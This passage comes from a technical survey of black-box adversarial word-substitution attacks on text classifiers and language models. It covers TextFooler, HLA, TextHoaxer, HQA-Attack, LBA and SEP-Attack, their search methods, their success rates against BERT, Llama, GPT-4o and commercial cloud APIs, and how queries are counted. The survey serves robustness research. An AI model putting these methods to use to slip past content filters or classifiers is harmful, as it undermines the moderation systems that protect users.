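Later papers have criticised this step in two ways. *SEP-Attack* objects that deleting a word changes the context of the others, which makes the importance estimates inaccurate. TextFooler will replace the word rather than delete it. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* objects to the fixed order because changing the three highest-ranked words may fail where changing only the first and third would succeed. Its attack therefore tries different combinations as it runs.

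### How TextFooler replaces the words

TextFooler then takes the words in order of importance and looks for a replacement for each:

1. It collects up to 50 words whose counter-fitted vectors are closest to the original word's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and drops those that fail the USE similarity check.
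4. It compares the classifier's labels and scores for the texts that are left.

If any of these texts has a different label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the original label's score the most, or keeps the original word if no candidate lowers the score. The attack then moves to the next word, and it fails if it runs out of words before the label changes.

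In the example, TextFooler replaces "weak" first. Suppose "feeble" and "fragile" pass all the checks. Neither switches the label, so TextFooler keeps "feeble", which lowers the score for negative to 52%. Replacing the next word, "dull", with "flat" lowers the score to 42%, so the label becomes positive and the attack stops. The result is "The plot is flat and the acting is feeble", and the attack never tries to replace "plot" or "acting".

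The limits of 50 candidates and a minimum similarity of 0.7 are a compromise. Jin and colleagues note that a longer list or a lower minimum gives the attack more words to choose from but makes the altered sentences less similar to the originals.

### The 2019 results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked the smaller standard version of BERT, with 110 million parameters, on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. The success rates in the table are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

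| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% |

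Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler reduces almost all of their target models to below 10% accuracy while changing less than 20% of the words. For BERT, this holds on SNLI and MultiNLI, two collections of sentence pairs they also tested, but of the five datasets in the table, it holds only on Yelp. BERT's accuracy stayed above 10% on the other four, and on AG's News the attack changed 22% of the words.

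A small percentage can also mean many changed words. In a fake news article of average length, 11.7% is about 104 words, compared with three or four words in a typical MR review.

Jin and colleagues measured how much the ranking contributes by using a random order instead, while keeping the share of changed words and the method of choosing replacements the same. With the random order, BERT's accuracy after the attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR, from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG's News, and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs.

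On MR, this amounts to a success rate of about 21% with the random order and 87% with the ranking. The random version still used the scores to choose its replacements, so the gap measures only the value of the ranking, not of all the information in the scores. The random version also had to stop at the same share of changed words as the ranked version, and it might have switched more labels if allowed to change more words.

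### Score-based attacks on newer classifiers

The same basic method still worked on several later models in 2025. Belde and colleagues also ranked words by deleting them one at a time, then replaced them with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. On IMDB, this attack succeeded on 99% of texts against DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and on 98% against Llama 3, a 2024 language model from Meta. It changed 7% of the words on average in both cases. The conditions were looser than TextFooler's, because the replacement step they describe requires no minimum similarity and the attack could change any number of words.

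No model in their tests was reliably resistant. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, did best on IMDB, where the attack succeeded on 70% of texts, but on Yelp the rate was 95%. For Google's T5, the rates were 99% on IMDB and 74% on Yelp. Testing on a single dataset would therefore have been misleading about which of the two models was more robust.

An attack can also use scores without first ranking the words by importance. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a genetic algorithm like the one Alzantot and colleagues used. GAversary starts with 60 versions of a text, each with up to five randomly chosen words replaced. It favours the versions with the smallest gap between the correct label's score and the other label's score, so changes that narrow the gap survive.

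In its best result, GAversary lowered a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an older attack, lowered it to 27.6%. But GAversary changed almost twice as many words as the attacks it was compared with, and its texts were slightly less similar to the originals. Singh and colleagues also required no minimum semantic similarity and did not check parts of speech, which makes the task easier.

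TextFooler does much worse when queries are limited. *SEP-Attack* allowed it 100 queries per text, and TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 47.1% on MR, 18.8% on AG's News, 14.8% on Yelp and 7.1% on IMDB. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so TextFooler would exceed the limit by deleting each word once, before it replaced any.

### Attacks prepared on other models

An attacker without query access depends on transfer, where a text written to fool a substitute model also fools the target. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving texts that had fooled one model to two others. The table shows how often the other models still classified these texts correctly, so a high number means poor transfer. WordCNN is a neural network that reads short runs of words, and InferSent and ESIM are models for comparing two sentences.

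| Dataset | Model the texts had fooled | Accuracy of the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | WordLSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | WordCNN 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN 84.1%, WordLSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

Transfer was weak on IMDB, where the texts written against WordCNN hardly lowered BERT's accuracy from the 90.9% it had scored on unchanged reviews. Transfer was stronger on SNLI, but its sentences are about eight words long, so replacing a word can more easily change the correct answer, and some of the apparent errors may not be errors.

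Jin and colleagues conclude that texts written against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best, but their results mostly contradict this. Texts written against WordLSTM lowered WordCNN's accuracy to 74.9%, compared with 84.1% for those written against BERT. Texts written against BERT were more effective only when used on ESIM.

*SEP-Attack* gets much better transfer by using several substitutes. To attack BERT, it uses four other classifiers and measures how much higher each one scores the correct label than the highest-scoring wrong label. The attacker doesn't know which substitute most resembles the target, so the attack repeats its search with different weights for the four models. It first changes more of the text than the limit allows, then restores the words that matter least until the text is within the limit.

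From the resulting texts, the attack selects those that still do well against the substitutes when a few of their words are swapped for other synonyms, because a text that works only in one exact wording probably exploits a quirk of the substitutes. The attack doesn't need the target's feedback to write the texts, but it submits the ten best to the target and counts a success if any of them changes the label.

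With these ten tries, *SEP-Attack* succeeded against BERT on 70.2% of the MR reviews, 58.8% of the AG's News articles, 93.0% of the Yelp reviews and 99.1% of the IMDB reviews. An older method that runs TextFooler on a group of substitutes reached 19.1% on MR and 37.4% on IMDB.

The attack also worked on commercial services whose models the researchers could not inspect. In a test with 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded on 75.3% against Google Cloud and 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud. The best competing attack, with 100 queries per text, succeeded on 37.1% against Google and 59.8% against Alibaba. The lead on Alibaba is only about four reviews.

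On Yelp, the attack succeeded 65.0% of the time against Llama 3, 72.9% against Mistral 7B and 64.4% against GPT-3.5, all language models from 2024 or earlier. On AG's News, the rates were much lower, at 38.7%, 41.6% and 32.3% respectively. AG's News was also the hardest of the four datasets for the attack on BERT, perhaps because its articles are much shorter than Yelp reviews and contain fewer words to replace.

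## What changes when only the predicted label is returned?

TextFooler can't run without confidence scores, and some services don't show them. *TextDecepter* gives the example of a social network that filters toxic comments and shows its users only the decision, whereas Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer text classifiers that return scores.

Without scores to guide them, most label-only attacks start by replacing many words at random until the label changes. They then undo as many of the replacements as they can while the label stays wrong.

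### Why deleting single words reveals so little

In the earlier example, "The plot is dull and the acting is weak", the scores showed that "dull" matters more than "plot". An attacker who sees only labels can't tell which of the two matters more, because the label stays negative unless "weak" is deleted.

This short sentence is an easy case because deleting one word changes the label. A 215-word film review may contain a dozen complaints, and the classifier will probably still label it negative after any one of them is removed. The attacker could then use 215 queries deleting each word in turn, get the same label every time, and still not know which word to replace first.

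An attacker learns much more from changing a single word once the text is just across the decision boundary. In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues learned how important words were by making substitutions in a text that already had the wrong label. If putting an original word back restores the correct label, the attack needed that replacement, but if the label stays wrong, the replacement is probably unnecessary.

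### Crossing the boundary first

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, set out the order of work that most later attacks follow. Their attack, which Guo and colleagues call HLA, has three stages:

1. It picks 30% of the word positions at random and replaces the words there one at a time, each with a random synonym, until the label changes. As in TextFooler, each synonym must be among the 50 nearest words and be the same part of speech.
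2. It tries putting each original word back on its own and discards the restorations that bring back the correct label. It ranks the others by the similarity they give, then makes them in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label.
3. It uses a genetic algorithm to find closer synonyms for the words that are still changed.

Suppose the random replacements turn the example into "The story is flat and the acting is feeble". This changes three of the nine words, slightly over the 30% limit. The label is now positive and the similarity is 0.82. Restoring "plot" keeps the label positive and raises the similarity to 0.87. If restoring either "dull" or "weak" makes the label negative again, the second stage ends with "The plot is flat and the acting is feeble".

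The genetic algorithm then builds a pool of versions of this text. To improve a version, it changes one replaced word back to the original word. If that brings back the correct label, it tries every synonym and keeps the one that gives the highest similarity while the label stays wrong. It also combines pairs of versions by taking each word at random from one or the other. The pool holds up to 30 versions, and the algorithm runs for at most 100 rounds.

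Alzantot and colleagues used the target model's score to decide which versions of the text to keep. Maheshwary and colleagues instead use each version's similarity to the original text, which the attacker can calculate without a query. The attacker queries the target model only to check whether the label is still wrong.

When the algorithm chooses versions to combine, each version's probability of being chosen is proportional to e^z, where z is its similarity. This favours the better versions only slightly. For two versions with similarities of 0.87 and 0.82, the probabilities are 51.2% and 48.8%. Most of the increase in similarity must come from the choice of synonyms and from a rule that discards new versions worse than the best one so far.

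Maheshwary and colleagues left out stages to measure what each one contributes. The table gives the average share of changed words and the average similarity for attacks on BERT.

| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement only | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| With restoration | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
| With genetic search | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
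| With both | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

Most of the repair on the long reviews comes from restoring original words, which is also the simpler stage. On SNLI's short sentences, the final texts still average only 0.45 in similarity.

HLA did better than TextFooler in most of the comparisons, despite having less information. On MR, it lowered BERT's accuracy to 7.4% by changing 10.7% of the words, while TextFooler lowered it to 11.5% by changing 16.7%. Maheshwary and colleagues write that HLA lowers the remaining accuracy by at least 32% across all datasets and models, but in four of the 24 comparisons in their table, TextFooler left the model with the lower accuracy.

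HLA had two advantages that could explain why it was stronger despite receiving less information from the classifier. The experiment set no query budget, so HLA could try far more combinations than TextFooler, which goes through the words only once. HLA also had looser conditions, since Maheshwary and colleagues discarded texts with more than 25% of the words changed but set no minimum similarity.

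In one of their published examples, the model has to decide whether "Larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away" implies that a 90-minute journey could take us to larger ski resorts. The attack changes "ski" to "skating" in the second sentence, and the model's answer changes from "entailment" to "neutral". Since a ski resort is not a skating resort, "neutral" is arguably the right answer.

### Gradients, directions and groups of sentences

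HLA uses many queries on its pool of versions, and several versions may repeat the same test. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues) keeps only one version and tries to work out which direction to change it in.

They represent each replacement as an arrow from the original word's vector to the new word's vector. TextHoaxer nudges all the arrows in a random direction, finds the synonyms nearest to where they now point and replaces words until the label is wrong. It then compares the similarity of this new text, X_new, with that of the current text, X_adv. For word i, the estimated gradient is:

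g_i = −[Sim(X, X_new) − Sim(X, X_adv)] / β × u_i

Here u_i is the random direction for that word and β is the size of the nudge. If the similarity rises from 0.82 to 0.87 and β is 0.5, then g_i is −0.1 × u_i. The attack moves the arrow against the gradient, which in this case is a little way along u_i. If the similarity had fallen, the arrow would have moved the other way. Two penalties also push toward shorter arrows and fewer changed words.

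TextHoaxer estimates a gradient of similarity from a single small random change, whereas a white-box attacker uses the gradient of the classifier's scores. With 1,000 queries per text, TextHoaxer's adversarial texts against BERT on MR had an average encoder similarity score of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for HLA's. Ye and colleagues also asked people to rank the results of six attacks on 20 texts by similarity to the original. The worst attack had an average rank of 3.67. TextHoaxer and HLA tied for first at 3.39, so the gain in the encoder's score was too small to show up in the readers' rankings.

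*LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) switches between words and continuous vectors because one can't compute a gradient directly from discrete word replacements. It moves the text towards the decision boundary, estimates a gradient there and searches for words that fit it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *HQA-Attack* that inaccurate gradient estimates waste queries. They also found a flaw in how earlier attacks restore original words. Those attacks measure the benefit of each restoration once and restore words in order of benefit, although each restoration changes the text and may change the benefit of the next. HQA-Attack measures the benefits again after each restoration.

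HQA-Attack then improves the remaining replacements one at a time. To find a better replacement for "weak", for example, it tries a few random synonyms and keeps the one that gives the highest similarity among those that leave the label wrong. Suppose this "transition word" is "feeble", with a similarity of 0.87. HQA-Attack next calculates the similarity for some synonyms of "feeble", such as 0.89 for "frail" and 0.83 for "sickly". The differences from "feeble" are +0.02 and −0.04. Dividing each difference by the sum of their sizes, 0.06, gives weights of 1/3 and −2/3.

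The attack combines these into a direction that points partly towards "frail" and more strongly away from "sickly". It then chooses the synonym of "weak" that lies closest to that direction from "feeble" and keeps the label wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate the direction from similarities alone, so they query the target model only to test the random synonyms and the final choice.

*TextDecepter* is an exception to the reversed order. It starts from the original text and submits parts of it to the classifier for feedback. Consider the review "The acting is wonderful. The plot drags. The ending is a mess." The classifier labels the whole review negative, the first sentence positive and the other two negative. The attack adds each negative sentence separately to the positive one. If adding the second sentence leaves the label positive but adding the third makes it negative, the third sentence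 is more important.

Groups of sentences from the review also help to choose synonyms. Replacing "mess" with "jumble" may leave the whole review classified as negative but change the label of a two-sentence group to positive, and *TextDecepter* counts this as progress. This reasoning assumes that the sentences' effects add up, which may not hold for a classifier that reads sentences in context. The number of possible groups also doubles with each extra sentence, so testing them can take many queries. A one-sentence review has no smaller groups to test.

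*TextDecepter* reports success rates above 50% on all its target models, with about 3% of the words changed on IMDB. These rates are drops in accuracy in percentage points, so they are lower than the success rates among correctly classified texts. Unlike the other attacks described here, the attack only uses synonyms that meet a minimum similarity.

### How LBA searches

Attacks that settle on a replacement for one word and then move on may miss a better combination. For example, "flat" may be the best replacement for "dull" only while "weak" is replaced with "feeble". Guo and colleagues designed LBA to keep returning to words it has already changed. The method adapts Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which draws samples from a complicated distribution by taking random steps and accepting some of them.

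LBA begins with HLA's random replacements and puts back some of the original words. Then, until its query budget runs out, it repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes a random synonym for it. It calculates an acceptance rate, α, for each proposal without querying the target model, and submits the proposal as a query only if it passes.

For a current text x* and a proposal x′, the acceptance rate is:

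α = min(1, [π(x′) × g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) × g(x′ | x*)])

The function π is A × Q. Q is the weighted quality score, which combines the share of changed words, similarity, grammar and naturalness. For each position, LBA counts the label flips that included a change there, and A is proportional to e raised to that count. The g terms depend on S, the similarity of each text to the original, and in the published formula they reduce to a factor of e^(S(x*) − S(x′)).

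Suppose the current text's last change was to "weak", which has a count of 3. LBA now proposes changing "flat" to "bland" in the position of "dull", which has a count of 2. The quality would rise from 0.80 to 0.84 and the similarity from 0.87 to 0.89. Then:

α = e^(2 − 3) × (0.84 / 0.80) × e^(0.87 − 0.89) ≈ 0.37 × 1.05 × 0.98 ≈ 0.38

LBA draws a random number between 0 and β, a setting of the attack, and accepts the proposal if α exceeds that number. With β at 1, the proposal has a 38% chance of being accepted. Accepting some unpromising changes keeps the search from settling too early. If an accepted proposal leaves the label wrong, LBA again tries to restore original words.

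The factor of 0.98 is odd because Guo and colleagues introduced the g terms to guide the search towards texts close in meaning to the original, but the published formula slightly penalises a proposal for being more similar. The quality score has the opposite effect, so the search can still improve. The flip counts have a much stronger effect than either. A lead of one multiplies A by 2.7, and a lead of five multiplies it by 148.

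In an experiment on MR, adding the counts to the quality score raised the share of accepted proposals that gave a wrong label from 21.8% to 28.8%, and the average similarity from 0.83 to 0.85. Even with the counts, about seven in ten accepted proposals used a query and still returned the correct label.

LBA also depends on its random start, since it only revisits positions that the first stage changed. If the word that would have allowed the smallest change isn't among them, LBA can't find it. *TextHoaxer* states that the random start alone determines the accuracy after the attack, so all methods that use the same start have the same success rate. *LimeAttack* (2023) makes the same criticism of label-only attacks in general, and adds that the start limits the quality of the texts.

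### LBA's results

Guo and colleagues attacked six models with 500 texts from each dataset. They used MR, AG's News, Yelp and IMDB for WordCNN, WordLSTM and BERT, but only MR and Yelp for three language models. They based the query budgets on the average number of queries TextFooler used. The table shows the results for BERT on MR.

| Attack | Sees scores | Success with 50 queries | Similarity | Success with 150 queries | Similarity |
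|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | yes | 32.6% | 0.93 | 63.3% | 0.90 |
| TextFooler | yes | 13.7% | 0.88 | 73.2% | 0.85 |
| HLA | no | 90.7% | 0.72 | 94.6% | 0.78 |
| TextHoaxer | no | 90.7% | 0.79 | 94.6% | 0.85 |
| LeapAttack | no | 90.7% | 0.77 | 94.6% | 0.87 |
| HQA-Attack | no | 90.7% | 0.76 | 94.6% | 0.87 |
| LBA | no | 90.7% | 0.85 | 94.6% | 0.87 |

LBA's advantage on these short reviews is largest when queries are scarce. With 150 queries, its average similarity is almost the same as HQA-Attack's (0.8741 and 0.8735), although LBA still changes fewer words. Its lead is larger on long texts. With 400 queries on IMDB, LBA changes 4.2% of the words and reaches a similarity of 0.97, while the next best label-only attack, TextHoaxer, changes 14.1% and reaches 0.90.

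The language models were Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters, and a model that Guo and colleagues call GPT-4o but list as a "mini" version. The budget was 50 queries on MR and 200 on Yelp. All the label-only attacks again had the same success rate, given here as an approximate figure.

| Target model and dataset | Success | Words changed by LBA | LBA's similarity | Best other similarity |
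|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MR | about 90% | 14.9% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Vicuna, MR | over 90% | 11.4% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, MR | about 72% | 19.8% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2, Yelp | about 63% | 12.9% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Vicuna, Yelp | about 75% | 9.8% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, Yelp | about 51% | 22.3% | 0.77 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o was the hardest target on both datasets, and the attacks had to change more of the text to mislead it. On Yelp, even LBA replaced more than a fifth of the words. The success rates are a poor measure of LBA because they come from the random replacements. LBA contributes by making the finished texts closer to the originals.

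An attack with a good average score can still produce strange wording. In a restaurant review that called the service "top notch and prompt", LBA changed "notch" to "buttocks" and "prompt" to "expeditious" to fool Llama 2. Guo and colleagues present this as an example of LBA's superior similarity and fluency. A reader would probably still take the review as positive but would almost certainly notice the change. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o and volunteers check separately whether such texts keep their original labels.

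### Why 90.66% and 13.69% are not a ranking

The table for BERT on MR lists success rates of 90.66% for the label-only attacks and 13.69% for TextFooler, which uses confidence scores. The difference must come from the budget and from what each attack counts as a success, not from the missing scores, because an attacker with scores can always ignore them.

TextFooler uses about 20 queries to rank the words of an average MR review, which leaves 30 of a 50-query budget for testing synonyms. HLA's random start uses one query per replacement, so replacing 30% of the words in a 20-word review takes about six queries. With more queries, most of the gap in success rate disappears. Against WordLSTM with 150 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 95.6% of the reviews, compared with 97.4% for the label-only attacks.

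Label-only attacks also generally set no minimum similarity. They try to maximise similarity or quality and accept the result, whereas TextFooler may reject a synonym that switches the label because the similarity is too low. HLA counts a text with a similarity of 0.72 as a success, but a score-based attack with a threshold of 0.80 would reject it and keep searching.

Guo and colleagues' experiment allowed even more word changes than the original test of HLA. With 100 queries on AG's News, HLA changed an average of 39.3% of the words, whereas Maheshwary and colleagues would have discarded any text with more than 25% of its words changed.

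A minimum similarity would affect some datasets more than others. *TextHoaxer* reports that BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell to 1.3%, but the adversarial texts had an average similarity of 0.39. If no similarity is negative, at most 48% of these texts can meet a minimum of 0.80, because a larger share would push the average above 0.39.

The same reasoning gives limits for the MR experiment. Suppose a share p of LBA's adversarial texts reaches a similarity of 0.80. Their similarities can't exceed 1, and the others are below 0.80, so the average must be less than p + 0.80 × (1 − p). Since the average is 0.848, p must be more than 0.238. At a threshold of 0.80, LBA would succeed on at least 21.6% of the reviews and at most the original 90.7%. The table applies this to each attack with 50 queries. The upper limits assume that no similarity is negative.

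| Attack | Success without a common threshold | Possible success at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 32.6% | 20.7% to 32.6% |
| TextFooler | 13.7% | 5.8% to 13.7% |
| HLA | 90.7% | 0% to 81.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 90.7% | 0% to 90.0% |
| LeapAttack | 90.7% | 0% to 87.7% |
| HQA-Attack | 90.7% | 0% to 86.3% |
| LBA | 90.7% | 21.6% to 90.7% |

At a similarity threshold of 0.80, LBA would stay ahead of TextFooler even in the worst case, but we can't tell from the averages whether it would beat TextBugger. At 0.90, the averages imply a success rate of at least 8.7% for TextBugger, while LBA's could be as low as zero. These limits assume that the texts are filtered after the attack has finished. An attack that aimed for a particular threshold from the start might do better, especially LBA, which gives similarity only a quarter of the weight in its quality score.

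Average similarities from different papers aren't directly comparable. TextHoaxer's average against BERT on MR was 0.67 with 1,000 queries in Ye and colleagues' original paper, but 0.79 with only 50 queries in Guo and colleagues' test. More queries should raise the similarity. One likely reason for the reversal is that Ye and colleagues' random start succeeded on almost every text, so their average includes more difficult texts.

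The full distribution of similarities would show directly what share of the texts passes any given threshold. Guo and colleagues give only averages in their main results, but they plot the distributions for the smallest budgets and report that a larger share of LBA's texts reaches any given similarity. Since the label-only attacks all start with the same successes, LBA would have the highest success rate among them at any common threshold.

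*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test with common thresholds. It attacks fact-checking systems that look up evidence for a claim and return only "true" or "false". One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the instructions after each failure, with a limit of ten queries. Every rewrite must reach 0.61 on one similarity measure and 0.77 on another. GPT-4o must also confirm that the main assertion is unchanged, and a smaller model checks the grammar and readability.

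Bethany and colleagues applied the same conditions to TextFooler, TextBugger and two other score-based attacks. Their own attack succeeded on 20.0% to 40.3% of the claims against three modern systems, while none of the score-based attacks exceeded 3.9%. This still doesn't show how much scores help an attack at a common threshold, because the fact-checking systems return no scores. The older attacks had to prepare their texts on a substitute model, while the new attack could query the target directly.

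Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They also tested a version of their attack that queried the target but never revised its instructions, which succeeded on 14.6% to 35.9% of the claims. They attribute most of the gap to rewriting whole sentences instead of replacing single words. Separating that effect from the effect of direct access would also require running a word-level label-only attack, such as LBA, against the same systems with the same thresholds.

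## How are queries counted and limited?

The query count of an attack is the number of texts it submits to the classifier while working on one original text. Published averages for TextFooler against BERT on the MR film reviews range from 77 to 166. Researchers differ in what they count, and they often don't state what they included.

### What goes into the count

Guo and colleagues count the queries that label-only attacks use for their random start. Leaving these out would favour label-only attacks, though only slightly on short texts.

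An attack may also propose the same text twice. For example, LBA picks positions and synonyms at random, so it can return to a wording it has already tried. An attacker who records earlier answers need not submit that wording again, so the query count depends on whether it includes every text proposed or only those sent to the classifier.

How failed attacks are counted matters more. Suppose an attack succeeds on eight texts after 50 queries each and fails on two others after 200 each. The average is 50 queries over the successes and 80 over all ten texts. Dividing all 800 queries by the eight successes gives 100 queries per adversarial text. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) averages over successes only, which gives the lowest of the three figures whenever failed attacks use more queries on average than successful ones.

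Calls to the similarity model usually don't count as queries, because the attacker can run a sentence encoder on their own computer. Liu and colleagues count them separately for HQA-Attack. By their worst-case estimate, restoring original words in a text with six replacements takes 21 similarity calculations and between 6 and 21 queries. To someone attacking a paid service, only the queries matter. A developer who wants thousands of adversarial texts for training has no query limit but has to wait for the encoder. Yoo and colleagues use the number of queries to represent running time, which leaves out the time spent on the encoder.

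Some attacks also reuse results from earlier texts. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) records how far each synonym lowered the classifier's score in previous attacks. When the same word comes up again, it submits only the synonyms whose past effect was significantly larger than that of a benchmark synonym, by default one that ranks about 30% of the way down the list. Against BERT on MR, this lowered the average number of queries from TextFooler's 144.7 to 86.3, and BERT's accuracy after the attack was only one percentage point higher. The record is empty for the first text, so an average over 1,000 reviews overstates the saving for an attacker with a single text to get past the classifier.

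### A rough count for TextFooler

TextFooler's count is easy to estimate. It submits the original text once, then once more for each word with that word deleted, and then up to 50 synonyms for each word it attacks. For a text of n words, of which it attacks m:

queries ≤ 1 + n + 50m

A 20-word review therefore takes 21 queries before the attack tries any synonyms. Attacking one word brings the maximum to 71 queries, and attacking three brings it to 171.

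The table compares this with the averages that Jin and colleagues report for BERT. The rough count assumes that TextFooler attacks only the words it changes and submits all 50 synonyms for each. The number of changed words is also approximate, because it is the average length multiplied by the average share of changed words.

| Dataset | Words in text | Words changed | Rough count | Reported queries | Reported queries per word |
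|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 3.3 | 188 | 166 | 8.3 |
| AG's News | 43 | 9.5 | 517 | 357 | 8.3 |
| Yelp | 152 | 21.1 | 1,209 | 827 | 5.4 |
| IMDB | 215 | 13.1 | 872 | 1,134 | 5.3 |
| Fake News | 885 | 103.5 | 6,063 | 4,403 | 5.0 |

On four of the datasets, the reported figure is 12% to 32% below the rough count. This is expected because many words have fewer than 50 synonyms that are similar enough and have the right part of speech.

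On IMDB, the reported figure is higher than the rough count. After the first 216 queries, 918 remain, and at 50 per word these must cover at least 18 words, although the attack changed only about 13. TextFooler leaves a word unchanged if no synonym lowers the score, but the queries it used to test those synonyms still count. Failed attacks may also raise the average, because they try every available word of a long review.

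The number of queries also depends on the target model. Attacks on the same IMDB reviews took an average of 524 queries against WordCNN, less than half as many as against BERT. Successful attacks changed 3.5% of the words for WordCNN, compared with 6.1% for BERT.

Jin and colleagues' description of TextFooler is ambiguous about which candidates it submits to the classifier. In their pseudo-code, the attack checks the similarity of each candidate first and submits only those that pass. In their prose, it submits every candidate and checks the similarity of each one as well. The second version would use more queries to find the same adversarial text.

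### Four averages for one attack

Four groups have published an average for TextFooler against BERT on MR.

| Source | Average queries | Reviews in the sample | Minimum word similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 166 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 86.6% |
| Lv and colleagues | 144.7 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 89.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 110 | 500 | not stated | 73.2% within 150 queries |
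| Morris and colleagues | 77.0 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 91.1% |

Some of the differences in set-up are known. Jin and colleagues' BERT model labelled 86.0% of the original reviews correctly and Lv and colleagues' labelled 90.4%, so the two models were not identical. Morris and colleagues ran the attack in the TextAttack library, and Guo and colleagues took their BERT model from the same library.

Differences in minimum word similarity can't explain the whole range, because two of the four groups both used 0.5 but averaged 144.7 and 77.0 queries. It is unclear whether each average includes failed attacks and repeated texts, whether all four groups used the same sentence-similarity threshold, and how much their samples overlap.

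This makes it risky to compare a new attack with a number copied from an older paper. An attack that averages 100 queries on MR would look more efficient than TextFooler by three of these figures and less efficient by the fourth. Running both attacks on the same texts with the same code is safer.

### How the similarity threshold changes the count

A stricter similarity threshold can raise or lower the number of queries. It rules out some synonyms before the attacker submits them, which saves queries on each word. But the remaining synonyms may change the classifier's output less, so the attacker has to try replacing more words.

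Suppose a 20-word review has ten words that the attack may replace. The numbers here are made up.

| Similarity check | Synonyms submitted per word | Words attacked | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 2 | label changes | 111 |
| Moderate | 30 | 4 | label changes | 141 |
| Very strict | 1 | 10 | attack fails | 31 |

Jin and colleagues' own experiment resembles the first two rows. Removing the sentence-similarity check lowered the average number of queries from 166 to 131 on MR and from 1,134 to 884 on IMDB. The share of changed words also fell, from 16.7% to 14.8% on MR and from 6.1% to 4.0% on IMDB, so the attacks were succeeding sooner. On SNLI, where sentences are very short, the average number of queries fell only from 60 to 57.

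Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but set stricter limits on word and sentence similarity and added a grammar check. The average number of queries on MR fell from 77.0 to 27.1. For a 20-word review, that leaves about six queries for testing synonyms after the attack has ranked the words.

The average of 27.1 queries is low because most of these attacks ran out of permitted words, and the success rate fell from 91.1% to 10.6%. If both averages cover all the attacked texts, the attack became less efficient, rising from about 85 queries per adversarial text to about 256.

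### Greedy and genetic search under the same constraints

TextFooler searches greedily, never reconsidering a replacement, and needs far fewer queries than Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic attack's published results and found that it succeeded more often, with rates of 99.7% against 97.0% on IMDB and 95.8% against 70.0% on SNLI.

The two attacks had different constraints, however, and TextFooler accepted less similar synonyms. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both searches under the same constraints against BERT on MR.

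| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | greedy | 91.1% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's own | genetic | 95.0% | 3,225.7 |
| Stricter | greedy | 10.6% | 27.1 |
| Stricter | genetic | 12.0% | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search did better at both levels. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's earlier lead came from looser constraints, not a better search. They didn't repeat the earlier comparisons on IMDB and SNLI, so the result shows that those rankings were unreliable, but not that they would reverse. It also shows that a higher success rate can't be credited to the search method if the constraints also changed.

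Under the stricter constraints, the genetic search also used about 164 times as many queries to gain 1.4 percentage points, which is at most 14 of the 1,000 reviews. If the averages cover all attacked texts, each additional success required roughly 315,000 queries. A developer who wants to find every weakness in their own model might accept that, but it is hard to imagine anyone paying for that many queries on a commercial service.

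Yoo and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to more search methods. Within each test, every method used the same synonym source and constraints. The table gives their results for BERT with WordNet synonyms. W is the number of words in the text, T is the largest number of synonyms for any word, p is the number of versions in a pool and g is the number of rounds.

| Search method | Queries grow with | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | MR: success | MR: queries |
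|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | W × T | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
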